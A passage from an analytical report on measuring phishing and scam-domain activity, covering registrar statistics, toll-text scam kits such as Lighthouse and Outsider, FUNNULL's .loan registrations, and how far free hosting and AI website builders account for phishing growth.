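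By contrast, the registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains and paused 8,160 of those domains, or 79.1 percent, with an average response time of 2.0 days. It later restored 350. Interisle found that 87.6 percent of NiceNIC's new domains in 2025 were on a blocklist and malicious.

Both sets of figures could be accurate. Interisle's .pink and .gift cases mostly concern other registrars, and the two organisations calculate their percentages from different totals. Suppose lists add 10,000 of a registrar's domains, people complain to the registrar about 4,000 of them, and it suspends 3,200. The registrar can truthfully report that it suspended 80 percent of the domains people complained about, and a researcher can just as truthfully report that it suspended 32 percent of those listed. A high suspension rate is also weak evidence of good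 screening, because a registrar can sell thousands of domains to criminals every month and still suspend most of the ones people report. NiceNIC has a commercial interest in the flattering figure, as Interisle's sponsors do in the unflattering one.

Registrars and groups that measure phishing also disagree about which reports are valid. Levy (2026), a lawyer at the registrar Tucows, forwarded figures from NameCheap to an ICANN mailing list. NameCheap and its sister company Spaceship, which together manage more than 27 million domains, received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 and confirmed 116,871, or 27 percent. Registrars cite such figures to show how much time they spend on complaints they cannot act on.

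Some of the unconfirmed 73 percent of reports may have been correct. A typical campaign is over within a day, so an employee who opens a report two days later may find an empty page, and a site that hides from investigators will look harmless. Some reports will also be duplicates, since NiceNIC received an average of 2.7 complaints per domain. The 116,871 figure counts confirmed reports, so it could be well above the number of phishing domains, or below it if many sites vanished before anyone looked.

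Nobody outside the registrars can easily check this. *SME, weighing in (fork)*, another message on an ICANN list, reports just under 100,000 phishing complaints in 2025 for a single registrar. The registrar's manager, who wrote the message, explains that registrars must keep records but need not compile statistics from them, and that this count was available only because of an unrelated internal project.

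### Domains aged before use

Some criminals buy a domain and leave it idle for months, because the scoring systems behind many blocklists rate new domains as riskier. Interisle calls this ageing, and it helps explain why 2.32 million domains created in 2024 appeared on blocklists only between June and December 2025.

These domains were between five months and nearly two years old when a list added them. All were too old for the 90-day rule that Interisle uses to recognise malicious domains, so it has to rely on other signs, such as a domain's name or its membership of a batch. *INFERMAL* applied the same 90-day limit and dropped older domains. A study that does this will conclude that phishers use their domains quickly, partly because it has excluded the phishers who waited.

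Ageing is only one explanation for a late listing. A scam site may have operated for a year before anyone noticed it, or a criminal may have hacked a legitimate site that was a year old. The total of 2.32 million includes all three. Passive DNS could help separate them. An aged domain should have almost no lookups for months and then a sudden burst, while an undetected scam or a real business would have lookups throughout.

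The delay between registering a domain and using it affects when a trend appears in blocklist data. If criminals responded to stricter blocklists by holding new domains for six months before use instead of one, listings would dip for five months and then recover, even though the number of domains they bought had not changed. An analyst might attribute the dip to a new safeguard at an AI company and the recovery to a new model.

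### Domains that last less than a day

At the other extreme, registrars remove some domains so quickly that they never appear in the daily zone file. Sommese and colleagues confirmed 42,358 such domains, and more than half lasted less than six hours.

The researchers first searched for names that appeared in certificate logs but never in a zone file. They found 68,042, but some did not exist when they were certified. A certificate issuer could reuse a check of who controlled a domain for up to 398 days, so it could certify a domain that had since lapsed. About a third of the 68,042 names had no retrievable registration record, and nearly all of those had existed at some earlier date. The researchers excluded them, along with names that turned out not to be new.

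Even so, the certificate search found only a fraction of the real total. SIDN, the registry for the Dutch ending .nl, keeps exact times for every creation and deletion. Between November 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 714 domains that lasted less than 24 hours, of which 334 never appeared in a daily snapshot. The certificate search found 99 of those 334, or 30 percent. If it did no better for generic endings, the true number would be about 140,000, not the 42,358 it found. That estimate is uncertain because .nl is much smaller and its buyers may obtain certificates more or less often.

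Commercial data fills only part of the gap. For domains registered on 9 May 2024, Sommese and colleagues compared their results with a paid feed based on passive DNS. Together, the two sources found 855 short-lived domains, but only a third appeared in both.

Registries are better placed than outside researchers to study how long phishing domains last. Outside researchers have to reconstruct events from whatever traces a domain leaves. *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* uses data from the registries for .nl, .ie and .be (the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium), which together manage more than 8 million active domains.

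Missing these domains may not matter much when measuring harm, because many were probably gone before they reached many victims. It matters more when measuring criminal activity, because the registrars that catch the most criminals on the first day leave the least evidence of them. Blocklists do not fill the gap, since they flagged few of these domains and nearly always after deletion. By contrast, only 5 percent of listed domains that lasted long enough to reach a zone file but were gone by February 2024 were listed after deletion.

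### How much warning registration gives

When a criminal uses a domain immediately, its registration gives at most hours of warning. Half of the domains imitating USPS were on a blocklist within 1.4 days (about 34 hours) of purchase. If the blocklists added these domains only after an attack, registration gave less than 34 hours of warning. The daily zone file can take most of that time to arrive. Certificate logs are faster but miss many new domains.

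Registries could publish new domains sooner. Verisign adds new .com and .net domains about every 60 seconds, and other registries add theirs every 15 to 30 minutes. Verisign once offered a feed of changes every five minutes, but ended it because spammers were using it to reach new domains before their owners had set up protection. Sommese and colleagues propose reviving such a feed for vetted subscribers. This would cut the delay from up to a day to minutes, and would include domains with no certificate.

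Acting faster would still leave the harder problem of deciding which domains to block. Registries added about 233,000 new gTLD domains a day in 2025, and a tenth of them were on blocklists by the following May. One crude answer is for email providers and browsers to distrust every domain for its first few weeks. Lim and colleagues' median of 17 days suggests that a quarantine of that length would cover at least half of the malicious domains that are eventually listed, since a domain listed within 17 days was normally in use by then. Mashood and Nabeel's median of 60 days suggests a smaller share. Either way, the quarantine would delay about nine unlisted domains for each one that was later listed.

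Criminals can defeat a quarantine on new domains by waiting, and some already do. In theory, an aged domain gives defenders months of notice, but they have only its name to judge until the owner puts something on it. It is more useful to check a long-idle domain when it obtains its first certificate or its lookups suddenly rise. The public feed that Sommese and colleagues built cannot catch these changes because it discards any name already in the zone file. A bank or browser maker would have to match each new certificate against months of earlier records, and would then have roughly the same few hours to act as with a newly registered domain.

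## Toll-road text scams and phishing kits

In early 2025, people across the United States received a wave of texts demanding payment for small, supposedly unpaid road tolls. Journalists, security companies and Google's lawyers have linked much of this wave to China-based businesses that rent phishing software to other criminals. This is one of the few surges in scam domains whose organisers are partly known, and their business methods could explain growth that an analyst might otherwise attribute to AI.

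Each text names a toll agency near the recipient, which the sender can guess from the phone number's area code. The link opens a copy of the agency's payment page, which collects card details. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025), the fraudsters usually load several stolen cards into the mobile wallets on one phone, then wait 7 to 10 days before selling the phone or using the cards. Losses can therefore occur a week or more after the website appears.

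### The toll domains that Oklahoma found

*Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67,907 domains that the State of Oklahoma confirmed as toll scams from user reports and its own investigations. Five domain endings (.xin, .top, .vip, .world and .win) accounted for 86.9 percent of them, and three registrars for 91.8 percent. The table compares some of these sellers with Interisle's figures for all their new domains in 2025.

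| Ending or registrar | Share of the toll domains | Share of all its new 2025 domains that were listed and malicious |
|---|---|---|
| .xin | 28.6% | 58.8% |
| .top | 26.4% | 34.6% |
| .vip | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| .com | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Dominet (HK) | 72.9% | 33.7% |
| NameSilo | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gname | 8.1% | 40.2% |

If nearly all the .xin domains used in toll scams were registered in 2025, toll scammers bought about one in six of the .xin domains sold that year.

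Some of the concentration probably reflects how Oklahoma searched. Its staff monitored hosting locations they already knew about and used passive DNS to find more domains. A search that starts from one group's servers will find many of that group's domains and miss groups that use other servers.

Registrations peaked in February 2025 at 24,342 domains, or 36 percent of the sample, while July and September 2024 had one each. Yet the FBI had warned about toll texts in April 2024 and received more than 59,000 complaints about them that year. The sample must therefore miss most of the 2024 scams, and part of the February peak may reflect when Oklahoma's search became effective. Munny and colleagues conclude from the peak that the scammers were coordinated, but a registrar's discount could also have caused the peak, and the study has no price data.

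The study's main finding about hosting is probably an error. Munny and colleagues report that suspended domains shared a server address with 37,893 domains on average, compared with 15,340 for active ones. An average that high is possible only if one address held more than half of the sample. Suspended domains no longer have a working address, so the researchers' software probably counted all the missing addresses as one shared address. The figures for domains on a known network are more useful. One network hosted 9,459 domains and Cloudflare's hosted 7,978, and fewer than half of the domains on each were suspended.

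The researchers also trained a model to predict suspension from a domain's ending and registrar. It was right 80.4 percent of the time, but the study's test statistics imply that about 79 percent of the domains were suspended, so always predicting suspension would have been almost as accurate. An early-warning system would need to distinguish scam domains from harmless ones, but the sample contains only confirmed scams, so the model can't show whether registration data makes that possible.

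### How criminals buy and rent kits

Most toll scammers need not design a payment page, because a phishing kit provides one. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 1,300 kits in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*. A typical kit contains templates that copy well-known websites, code that sends victims' details to the criminal by email or Telegram, and a filter meant to keep out security scanners, though 284 kits (22 percent) had no filter.

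The researchers measured copying by mapping how the functions in each kit's server code call one another and grouping kits with similar maps. They found 171 groups, and 276 kits (21 percent) had a structure identical to another kit's. The largest group had 17 kits, which imitated banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. These kits used the same code to send stolen data but differed in the messages shown to victims, some of the pages and the addresses that received the data.

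The researchers collected the kits between 2020 and March 2023, so nearly all predate AI tools that can build a working website from a prompt. Criminals were already mass-producing phishing pages by copying each other's code. The sample probably underrepresents rented phishing services, which can keep their code on their own servers.

Lighthouse, the service that Google sued in November 2025, is a rented phishing kit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Files Lawsuit to Dismantle 'Lighthouse' Smishing Kit* reports that it allegedly offered more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations, which customers could search by country. Google's lawyers called it "phishing for dummies". According to the complaint, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites* (2025), customers could buy licences lasting from a week to forever, with separate versions for text-message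 scams and fake shops.

Google alleges that the people around Lighthouse work in five groups, which develop the software, supply lists of targets, send the texts, cash out the stolen cards and run the online channels where customers get help. A newcomer can therefore buy most of the skills a phishing campaign requires.

Renting also makes separate criminals look coordinated. Suppose a service releases a set of toll templates on a Monday, and 500 customers each register 50 domains that week. A researcher would see 25,000 similar domains appear almost at once, many with the same registrar if the service recommends one, and could mistake them for one gang's campaign. Munny and colleagues' grouping software put 99.9 percent of the toll domains in a single cluster, which could result from one gang or from many customers of the same service.

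No single product launch explains the toll wave. The latest version of Lighthouse appeared on Telegram on 18 March 2025, after the wave peaked in February. Researchers associate Lighthouse with a group known as the Smishing Triad, which has operated since 2023. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google, in its complaint, counted 32,094 sites imitating the US Postal Service between July 2023 and October 2024.

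### Domain counts after the Lighthouse lawsuit

Google filed its lawsuit on 12 November 2025 against more than two dozen unnamed people, alleging racketeering and trademark infringement. Six months earlier, the security company Silent Push had estimated that the Smishing Triad had about 25,000 phishing domains active in any eight-day period. That would mean about a million domains a year if each lasted one day, or about 240,000 if each lasted 30 days.

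Neither Google nor Silent Push appears to have published a comparable figure for the months after the lawsuit, so the lawsuit's effect on Lighthouse's domains is unknown. APWG's and Interisle's phishing counts both dipped around that time and had recovered by July 2026. But they cover every kind of phishing, and APWG's began falling before the lawsuit, so they are weak evidence that the lawsuit had any effect. If it did reduce phishing overall, the reduction lasted less than nine months.

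Customers could also move to other services, such as Outsider, which had supplied kits and hosting since July 2023, according to CyberScoop. Google sued Outsider's operators in June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* reports that Google had detected more than 1.59 million web addresses linked to Outsider between November 2025 and April 2026, the months just after the Lighthouse lawsuit. Without an earlier figure for Outsider, nobody can tell whether Lighthouse's customers had moved there.

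The 1.59 million figure also greatly overstates the number of sites. Google's blog post attributes more than 9,000 fake websites and over a million fraudulent addresses to Outsider, which is roughly a hundred addresses per site.

A fall in the number of domains imitating toll agencies would not necessarily mean less fraud. In April 2025, Krebs on Security reported that the groups behind the toll and parcel texts had begun targeting bank customers directly. To an analyst who searched only for names resembling toll agencies, fraud would have appeared to fall while the same people continued to steal card details.

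In June 2026, the FBI, Google and the network company Lumen shut down the phishing service Outsider, seizing servers and thousands of domains. The FBI estimated losses at $1.9 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* reports 3.87 million stolen cards. That is about $490 a card, close to the $500 minimum that US sentencing guidelines assign to each stolen card, so the estimate may come from a formula rather than the money actually stolen. APWG's phishing count jumped that month, which would hide any immediate effect of the shutdown.

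### FUNNULL and the growth of .loan

Some large campaigns rely on infrastructure that one organisation buys in bulk. FUNNULL, which the US government sanctioned on 29 May 2025, provides domains and hosting to scam operations in Southeast Asia, including fake cryptocurrency investment sites. Americans have reported losing more than $200 million to these sites, an average of over $150,000 per person.

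Interisle examined the .loan ending because of its unusual growth, from about 7,000 domains in January 2024 to 132,258 by September 2025. Interisle attributes at least 100,000 of them to FUNNULL. Three quarters of the names in .loan consisted entirely of digits, including much of the sequence from 00001 to 99999. A few lines of ordinary code can generate such names, so this growth required no AI. Someone who looked only at the domain counts would have seen a nineteenfold increase in 20 months, coinciding with the rapid spread of AI tools.

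When the government announced the sanctions, the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains it had seen on FUNNULL's infrastructure. Only 56.6 percent appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors, even counting those listed after the FBI's announcement. The FBI's list provides an independent check on Interisle's assumption that blocklists catch three of every five criminal domains, but it covers only one organisation, which scattered related names across endings, registrars and dates.

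Interisle found that FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan domains after the sanctions, including large sets at US registrars, although the sanctions barred American companies from doing business with it. The registrars may not have known that FUNNULL was the buyer. Most of FUNNULL's existing .loan domains also stayed in the zone file.

Registrars and the registry removed 7.2 percent of the blocklisted .loan domains within a year of registration, while about 79 percent of the Oklahoma toll-scam domains were suspended. A name that imitates a toll agency is easier to recognize as fraudulent than a string of digits. Registrars did suspend an apparently unrelated batch of 86 .loan domains used for toll scams.

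By December 2025, .loan had shrunk to 118,486 domains, and expiry explains the decline better than a delayed effect of the sanctions. Domains bought when the surge began in August 2024 came up for renewal a year later, and .loan's renewal rate, previously between 40 and 70 percent, fell to 4.6 percent. Similar declines will follow any large campaign that uses one-year registrations, whether or not the authorities act.

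Not every large campaign consists of scam sites. Between January and October 2025, a buyer that Infoblox calls Revolver Rabbit registered at least 350,000 .bond domains, apparently for an advertising network. Other criminals used the network to spread information-stealing malware. A count of malicious registrations could include hundreds of thousands of these domains even if none hosted a fake payment page.

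### Separating the growth of kits from the use of AI

Phishing kits and AI are becoming harder to separate because kit sellers now promote AI. Brittain reports in *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* that Google alleges Outsider gave customers step-by-step instructions for creating phishing sites with AI tools, including Google's Gemini. The complaint includes screenshots from tutorial videos. Outsider, which cost as little as $88 a week, also imitated hundreds of sites, so a customer could run a campaign without using AI. Google's published totals do not separate AI-made pages from the rest.

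The text messages are not much help in detecting AI use. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 messaging scams that Reddit users had posted as screenshots between June 2020 and December 2025. Parcel-delivery texts had an average similarity of 96 percent, and toll texts also followed fixed templates. Earlier research links the parcel texts to phishing kits. A template doesn't rule out AI, because a kit developer could ask a chatbot for one message and give it to thousands of customers.

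Scams that start a conversation, such as romance and wrong-number scams, grew almost twice as fast as those that send a link. Lu and Butler note that conversation scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely available. But phishing kits spread in the same period, and the researchers say they cannot tell messages written by people from those written by AI. Kits are a weaker explanation for the growth in romance scams, which depend more on conversation than on a fake page. Chatbots, more workers in scam compounds, or more people posting on Reddit could explain that growth.

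Account records from a rented service would provide much better evidence. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers in December, each running ten sites. In January it cuts its price and adds an AI page generator. By June it has 1,800 customers.

| Customers in June | Number | Sites each | Total sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only templates | 1,200 | 10 | 12,000 |
| Use the AI generator | 600 | 15 | 9,000 |
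| All | 1,800 | | 21,000 |

The number of sites has risen by 11,000, and the 600 customers using AI run 43 percent of the June total. The number of sites that exist because of AI could be from zero to 9,000. It would be zero if the 600 were the most active customers and would have built just as many sites from templates. It would be 3,000 if each would otherwise have run ten sites, and 9,000 if none would have joined without the generator.

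Dates in the account records could narrow this range. Investigators could compare the change in each customer's output after they first used AI with the change among customers who joined at the same time and kept using templates. If the service cut its price and added the AI feature at different times, they could also check which change new customers arrived after. The servers seized from Outsider may contain these records, which can't be recovered from a count of domains.

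Google could provide evidence by matching requests to Gemini for fake pages with sites that later appeared. This evidence would cover only Gemini, and criminals can use other models. Google also has an interest in how people see Gemini's role.

Researchers without access to private records could look at which organisations the scammers imitate. If most of the new fake sites imitated brands that the kits already had templates for, the kits would be the simpler explanation for the growth. A rise in fake sites for small organisations with no template would be better evidence that AI was letting criminals reach new targets. Interisle's phishing figures fit the first pattern better, since attacks grew much faster than the number of brands imitated. However, Interisle's brand count could miss small organisations, and kit developers may use AI to write the templates.

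Cutting off a phishing service's access to AI would be a more direct test, but only if the rest of the service kept running. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a federal judge barred Outsider's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text scams. The order came in June 2026, the same month the FBI seized Outsider's servers, so either action could have caused any later fall in the number of its sites.

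## Phishing on free hosting and AI website builders

People who rented toll-scam kits still had to buy domains, and those purchases appeared in registration records. Fraudsters don't need to buy a domain if they use a free hosting platform or one of the many AI website builders that write a page and publish it under the builder's own domain. These pages barely appear in counts of domains and certificates. But their addresses identify the builder, which is the clearest infrastructure trace of AI that an outside researcher can find.

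### What a platform page leaves behind

The fraudster with the fake parcel site could have opened a free account on a hosting platform that Monday instead of buying a .top domain. Such a platform gives each customer a name under its own domain, so a project called "parcel" on example.com would appear at parcel.example.com.

| Record | Parcel page on its own .top domain | Same page on a free hosting platform |
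|---|---|---|
| Registration entry | New on Monday | The platform's own, often years old |
| Zone file | New name on Tuesday | No change |
| Certificate log | New entry on Monday | New entry only if the platform requests a certificate for each project |
| Server address | The fraudster's host, or a relay such as Cloudflare | The platform's |
| Who can remove the page | Registrar, registry or hosting company | The platform |

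Certificate logs may have no record of an individual phishing site because many platforms hold a wildcard certificate, which covers every name one level below a domain. Passive DNS can still help, since a browser has to look up the full name. It fails for services such as Google Sites, which put the page name after the slash, so every visitor's browser looks up the same Google address.

Mohamed Hamed, who runs the anti-phishing company PhishEye, explains in CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* why the usual complaint procedure fails too. A bank's fraud team normally finds a domain's registrar and sends it a notice. If the phishing page is on a platform, the registrar could act only by suspending the platform's whole domain, including all its legitimate sites. Only the platform can delete the page, and Hamed argues that recent anti-abuse rules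 do not cover platforms.

### Shares from 7 to 45 percent

PhishEye counted 29,300 phishing indicators (web addresses, domains and IP addresses) that first appeared between 15 July and 20 October 2026. Platforms hosted 9,169 of them, or 31.3 percent. Another 19,717 were on separate domains that criminals had either registered or hacked, and 414 were bare IP addresses. *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a much lower share from the security company Netcraft, which found that one in eight phishing addresses, or about 5,000, used free hosting. Interisle reports an even lower share.

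| Source | Sample | Unit | Share on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çolhak and colleagues | Two reporting feeds | Captured pages | 45% |
| PhishEye, in CircleID | Public feeds and certificate logs, July–October 2026 | Web addresses, domains and IP addresses | 31% |
| Netcraft, in Udinmwen | Phishing of US financial firms, January–June 2026 | Web addresses | About 12.5% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Interisle's blocklists, year to April 2026 | Attacks | 10% |
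| Cybercrime Information Center | Interisle's blocklists, May–July 2026 | Attacks | 7% |

Different data sources probably explain most of the gap between PhishEye's and Interisle's figures. PhishEye relies heavily on feeds of full web addresses, such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. Interisle takes most of its phishing domains from Spamhaus and SURBL, and a list that named a platform's whole domain would block millions of harmless pages. If a third of Interisle's attacks came from address feeds with PhishEye's 31 percent share, and the rest came from domain lists with no platform pages, Interisle would find about 10 percent on platforms, which is the share it reports. Nobody outside Interisle knows the real mix, but the two figures could describe the same phishing.

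The units differ as well. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology*, Interisle counts several addresses as one attack if they share a hostname and a target and are reported within seven days of each other. Fifty slightly different links to one platform page would therefore be fifty web addresses but one attack. The rule could also combine the attacks of two unrelated fraudsters who imitate the same bank on Google Sites in the same week, because their pages share a hostname.

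Interisle counts each platform's domain once in its totals of abused domains, however many phishing pages the domain carries. The 2023 study found more than 500,000 subdomain hostnames in use at 229 services, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. Those hostnames would add only about 229 to a count of domains. Counting this way makes sense for ranking registrars, which cannot police the pages, but it leaves most platform phishing out of the figures officials usually see.

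Researchers also disagree about which services to include. Google services such as Firebase Hosting and Blogger accounted for 38.8 percent of PhishEye's platform indicators, followed by Cloudflare with 25.7 percent, the hosting company Vercel with 11.4 percent and GitHub Pages with roughly 7 percent. But Google does not appear in the top ten that the security company Kaspersky published in Securelist's *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA*. Kaspersky may have left Google's services out of its analysis. Without Google, both rankings put Cloudflare first, Vercel second and GitHub third.

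Kaspersky's total depends on what the company counts. Securelist reports 224,984 third-level domains (names one step below a platform's own) and more than 390,000 phishing pages between August 2025 and July 2026. Kaspersky (2026) calls the 390,000 pages "attacks" in its press release. Hiru News carried an almost identical announcement that gave the figure as 209,000. Both announcements cover the same research, but someone who saw both could easily think that attacks had nearly doubled.

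A single attack can also fall into more than one category. In a campaign Securelist describes, a page on a hacked website sends victims to a page on Cloudflare's platform. One researcher might record this as a hacked domain, another as a platform page, and a third as both.

### A rise that was mostly a recovery

According to the Cybercrime Information Center, Interisle's 2026 study found that criminals used more than 1.1 million subdomain hostnames in phishing, malware and spam attacks, 67 percent more than a year earlier. That is slightly fewer than the nearly 1.2 million reported in the 2024 study. The 67 percent rise implies about 660,000 in the 2025 study, so the number apparently fell by some 45 percent before rising again.

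Phishing alone shows a similar dip. The figure for the year to April 2024 comes from Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), and the others from the Cybercrime Information Center.

| Period | Phishing attacks using subdomain services | Share of all phishing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Year to April 2024 | More than 450,000 | 24% |
| Year to April 2025 | 202,585 | 10.3% |
| Year to April 2026 | 432,990 | 10.2% |
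| November 2025–January 2026 | 163,341 | 13.5% |
| February–April 2026 | 95,769 | 9.3% |
| May–July 2026 | 102,947 | 7.1% |

Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) attributes most of the drop to a decrease in phishing on a single service, Google's Blogspot. Other providers account for the later growth, which could be large at individual platforms, including some that offer AI tools, even though the total has only recovered.

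Phishing on subdomain services rose 114 percent in the year to April 2026, but phishing of all kinds rose 117 percent in the same data. The platforms' share therefore hardly changed, and the increase alone doesn't show that criminals were moving to platforms. The share then fell to 7.1 percent in the latest quarter, even though the number of platform attacks rose slightly. The share also depends on the domain lists, so it would fall if Spamhaus labeled more of its domains as phishing, even if the platforms carried as many phishing pages as before.

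Phishers also used free hosting platforms before AI website builders existed, attracted by free accounts and trusted addresses. PhishLabs, a security company, reported that free hosts carried 14 percent of phishing attacks in 2018, after the number of such attacks more than doubled in a year. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) identified more than 31,400 phishing addresses on 17 free website builders. Techzine's *Explosive growth in phishing via Cloudflare Pages and Workers* reports a rise of 100 to 250 percent from 2023 in abuse of two Cloudflare services that publish whatever code a customer uploads.

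### When the platform looks like the phisher

Platform pages also make it harder to detect phishing from certificate logs. In *Phishing in the Noise*, Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) compared phishing pages on free hosting platforms, harmless pages on those platforms, phishing pages elsewhere, and popular legitimate sites. They collected features of each site's certificate, log entry and web address. They analysed certificates and domains separately because one wildcard certificate can cover thousands of pages.

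They then asked whether each feature depended more on the type of hosting or on whether the page was phishing. They measured this with a statistic written η (the Greek letter eta), also known as the correlation ratio. Its square is the share of a feature's variation that a grouping accounts for:

*η² = variation between the groups ÷ total variation*

η is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but all members of each group have the same value.

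For example, five ordinary sites have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 subdomain levels in their addresses, and five platform pages have 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The group averages are 0.6 and 1.2, and the overall average is 0.9. Each group average is 0.3 from the overall average, so the variation between groups is 10 × 0.3², or 0.9. The squared distances of the ten values from the overall average add up to 2.9. Dividing 0.9 by 2.9 gives an η² of 0.31, and its square root is 0.56.

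In the real data, hosting type was most strongly associated with subdomain levels (η = 0.54), and phishing with the certificate's validity period (η = 0.31). Squaring these figures shows that hosting type accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in subdomain levels, while phishing accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in validity periods. Many apparent signs of phishing were signs of the hosting provider. The 0.54 is partly a matter of definition, since a page beneath a platform's domain always has an extra level in its address, but a detector can still mistake that level for evidence of crime.

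For example, a collection might contain 1,000 phishing pages, 450 of them on platforms, and 1,000 popular legitimate sites, 20 of them on platforms. The table shows how a crude rule that flags every platform page would perform on this collection and on another that contains only platform pages.

| Test collection | Phishing pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
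| 1,000 phishing pages and 1,000 popular sites | 450 | 20 | 96% |
| 450 phishing pages and 450 harmless pages, all on platforms | 450 | 450 | 50% |

The rule seems excellent on the mixed collection because popular sites rarely use free hosting, but among platform pages it does no better than chance. Real detectors use many features and would not fail so completely, but they can learn the same mistake from their training data. When Nowak and colleagues tested two existing log-based detectors on platform pages alone, they found that the provider-managed infrastructure made both difficult to use directly.

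Çolhak and colleagues found a related problem in their own collection. Outside free hosting, Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates of 68.0 percent of phishing pages but only 38.3 percent of harmless ones. Of the phishing certificates, 92.8 percent lasted no more than 91 days, while 38.2 percent of harmless sites had certificates lasting more than 180 days. Phishing pages were also more likely to have none of the security headers the researchers checked (44.3 percent against 22.9 percent), which tell a visitor's browser how to handle a page safely.

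A hosting platform or website builder chooses the certificate issuer, the certificate's lifetime and usually the default headers for every customer. A phishing page can therefore have better security settings than a legitimate business's self-hosted website. Çolhak and colleagues found that such defaults could reverse some of the usual differences between phishing and harmless pages.

A certificate's validity period will become less useful outside platforms too, as the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days and popular sites can no longer get year-long certificates.

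### How security companies decide that AI made a page

Website builders that generate pages from a prompt are a special case of platform hosting. Four security companies have tried to measure their abuse. Gen, which makes Norton antivirus software, published *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025). Netcraft discussed its figures in *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*, where "vibe coding" means describing software in words and letting AI write it. The email security company Cofense published *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026). Trend Micro counted fake captcha pages, which ask visitors to prove they are human before passing them to a phishing form.

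| Source | Count | What places a page in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Rubín and colleagues | About 140,000 blocked sites, January–August 2025 | Apparently, an address on one of 40 website builders |
| Netcraft, platform A | Fewer than 250 reports a month in January 2025, more than 4,000 by October | A report about an unnamed AI builder |
| Netcraft, platform B | About 10 attacks a month, rising within a year to more than 1,500 in March 2026 | An attack on an unnamed platform, using AI tools |
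| DeHarty | A rising line on a chart, 2022–2026 | Use of Vercel |
| Trend Micro | 98 fake captcha pages in 2025: 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable, 3 on Netlify | An address on one of the three platforms |

Gen calls its 140,000 sites AI-generated, but Rubín and colleagues describe no test of whether AI wrote them. Their examples include addresses on Webflow, Squarespace and Odoo, which let people build pages by hand long before they added AI tools. The total is better read as a count of malicious pages on website builders. It also gives little information about harm. Gen reports protecting nearly 190,000 users from these scams, fewer than two for each blocked site, but that figure covers only its own customers.

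Cofense's rule is broader still, because developers can publish any code on Vercel, whether a person or an AI wrote it. DeHarty describes Vercel as an AI tool, but the chart of its abuse begins in 2022, a year before the company released v0, its AI page generator, so v0 cannot account for the earliest abuse on the chart. DeHarty also reports that criminals used Vercel's AI to make fake recruitment pages imitating Nike and Adidas, but doesn't explain how Cofense established this.

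Trend Micro counts Vercel and Netlify as AI platforms partly because developers can easily connect AI coding assistants to them, a standard that nearly every modern hosting service would meet. Lovable, a builder that works mainly from prompts, is the most informative of the three, but 43 pages are too few to establish a trend. Trend Micro saw activity rise sharply between February and April 2025, subside, and rise again in August. A few campaigns could produce that pattern. The count may also be low, since automated scanners often stop at the captcha before reaching the login form.

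The definition is even looser in headlines. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports Kaspersky's finding that phishers were misusing Tencent EdgeOne Pages, but the article itself describes EdgeOne Pages as a platform for creating and hosting web applications.

The share of phishing links attributed to AI builders in Kaspersky's data depends heavily on which rule defines an AI builder. None of the top ten domains belongs to a builder that works mainly from prompts, so any such builders must be among the "other" services, which had 17.9 percent of phishing links. Wix Studio and Webflow had 2.9 percent between them, Vercel had 13.8 percent and Netlify had 10.0 percent. The lower figures below assume that none of the "other" services is an AI builder, and the upper figures assume that all of them are.

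| Services treated as AI builders | Lowest share of platform phishing links | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Only builders that work mainly from prompts | 0% | 17.9% |
| Also Wix Studio and Webflow | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Also Vercel and Netlify | 26.7% | 44.6% |

The same year of data could support a claim that AI website builders host either almost no platform phishing or more than a quarter of it.

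### Pages that leave the builder

Searching for the builder's subdomain also misses some AI-written pages, because many builders let customers export the code or connect a domain they own. Luke Wood, who manages infrastructure partnerships at Netcraft, says that identifying AI-generated sites is "not an exact science" and that a site without the builder's subdomain can look like any other. Netcraft confirmed AI involvement in some cryptocurrency scams from prompt text that criminals had left in the pages, but that evidence comes from page content rather than infrastructure.

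Suppose AI wrote 300 phishing pages, and 100 of them are on AI website builders' subdomains, along with 80 handmade phishing pages. An analyst who counts every phishing page on those subdomains as AI-written would get 180, wrongly including the 80 handmade pages and missing 200 AI-written ones. If more criminals moved their pages to their own domains the following year, the count would fall even if AI wrote just as many.

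Quick removal by platforms affects the count in the opposite direction. Rubín and colleagues contacted 12 of the builders with the most malicious sites and thanked several, including Lovable, Webflow and Elementor, for banning the sites quickly. DeHarty points out that nothing stops an attacker from creating another page. A fraudster who replaces each page as it disappears will use 10 pages in a month if each lasts three days, and 30 if each lasts one day. Faster removal could therefore triple the number of phishing sites on a builder with no increase in fraudsters.

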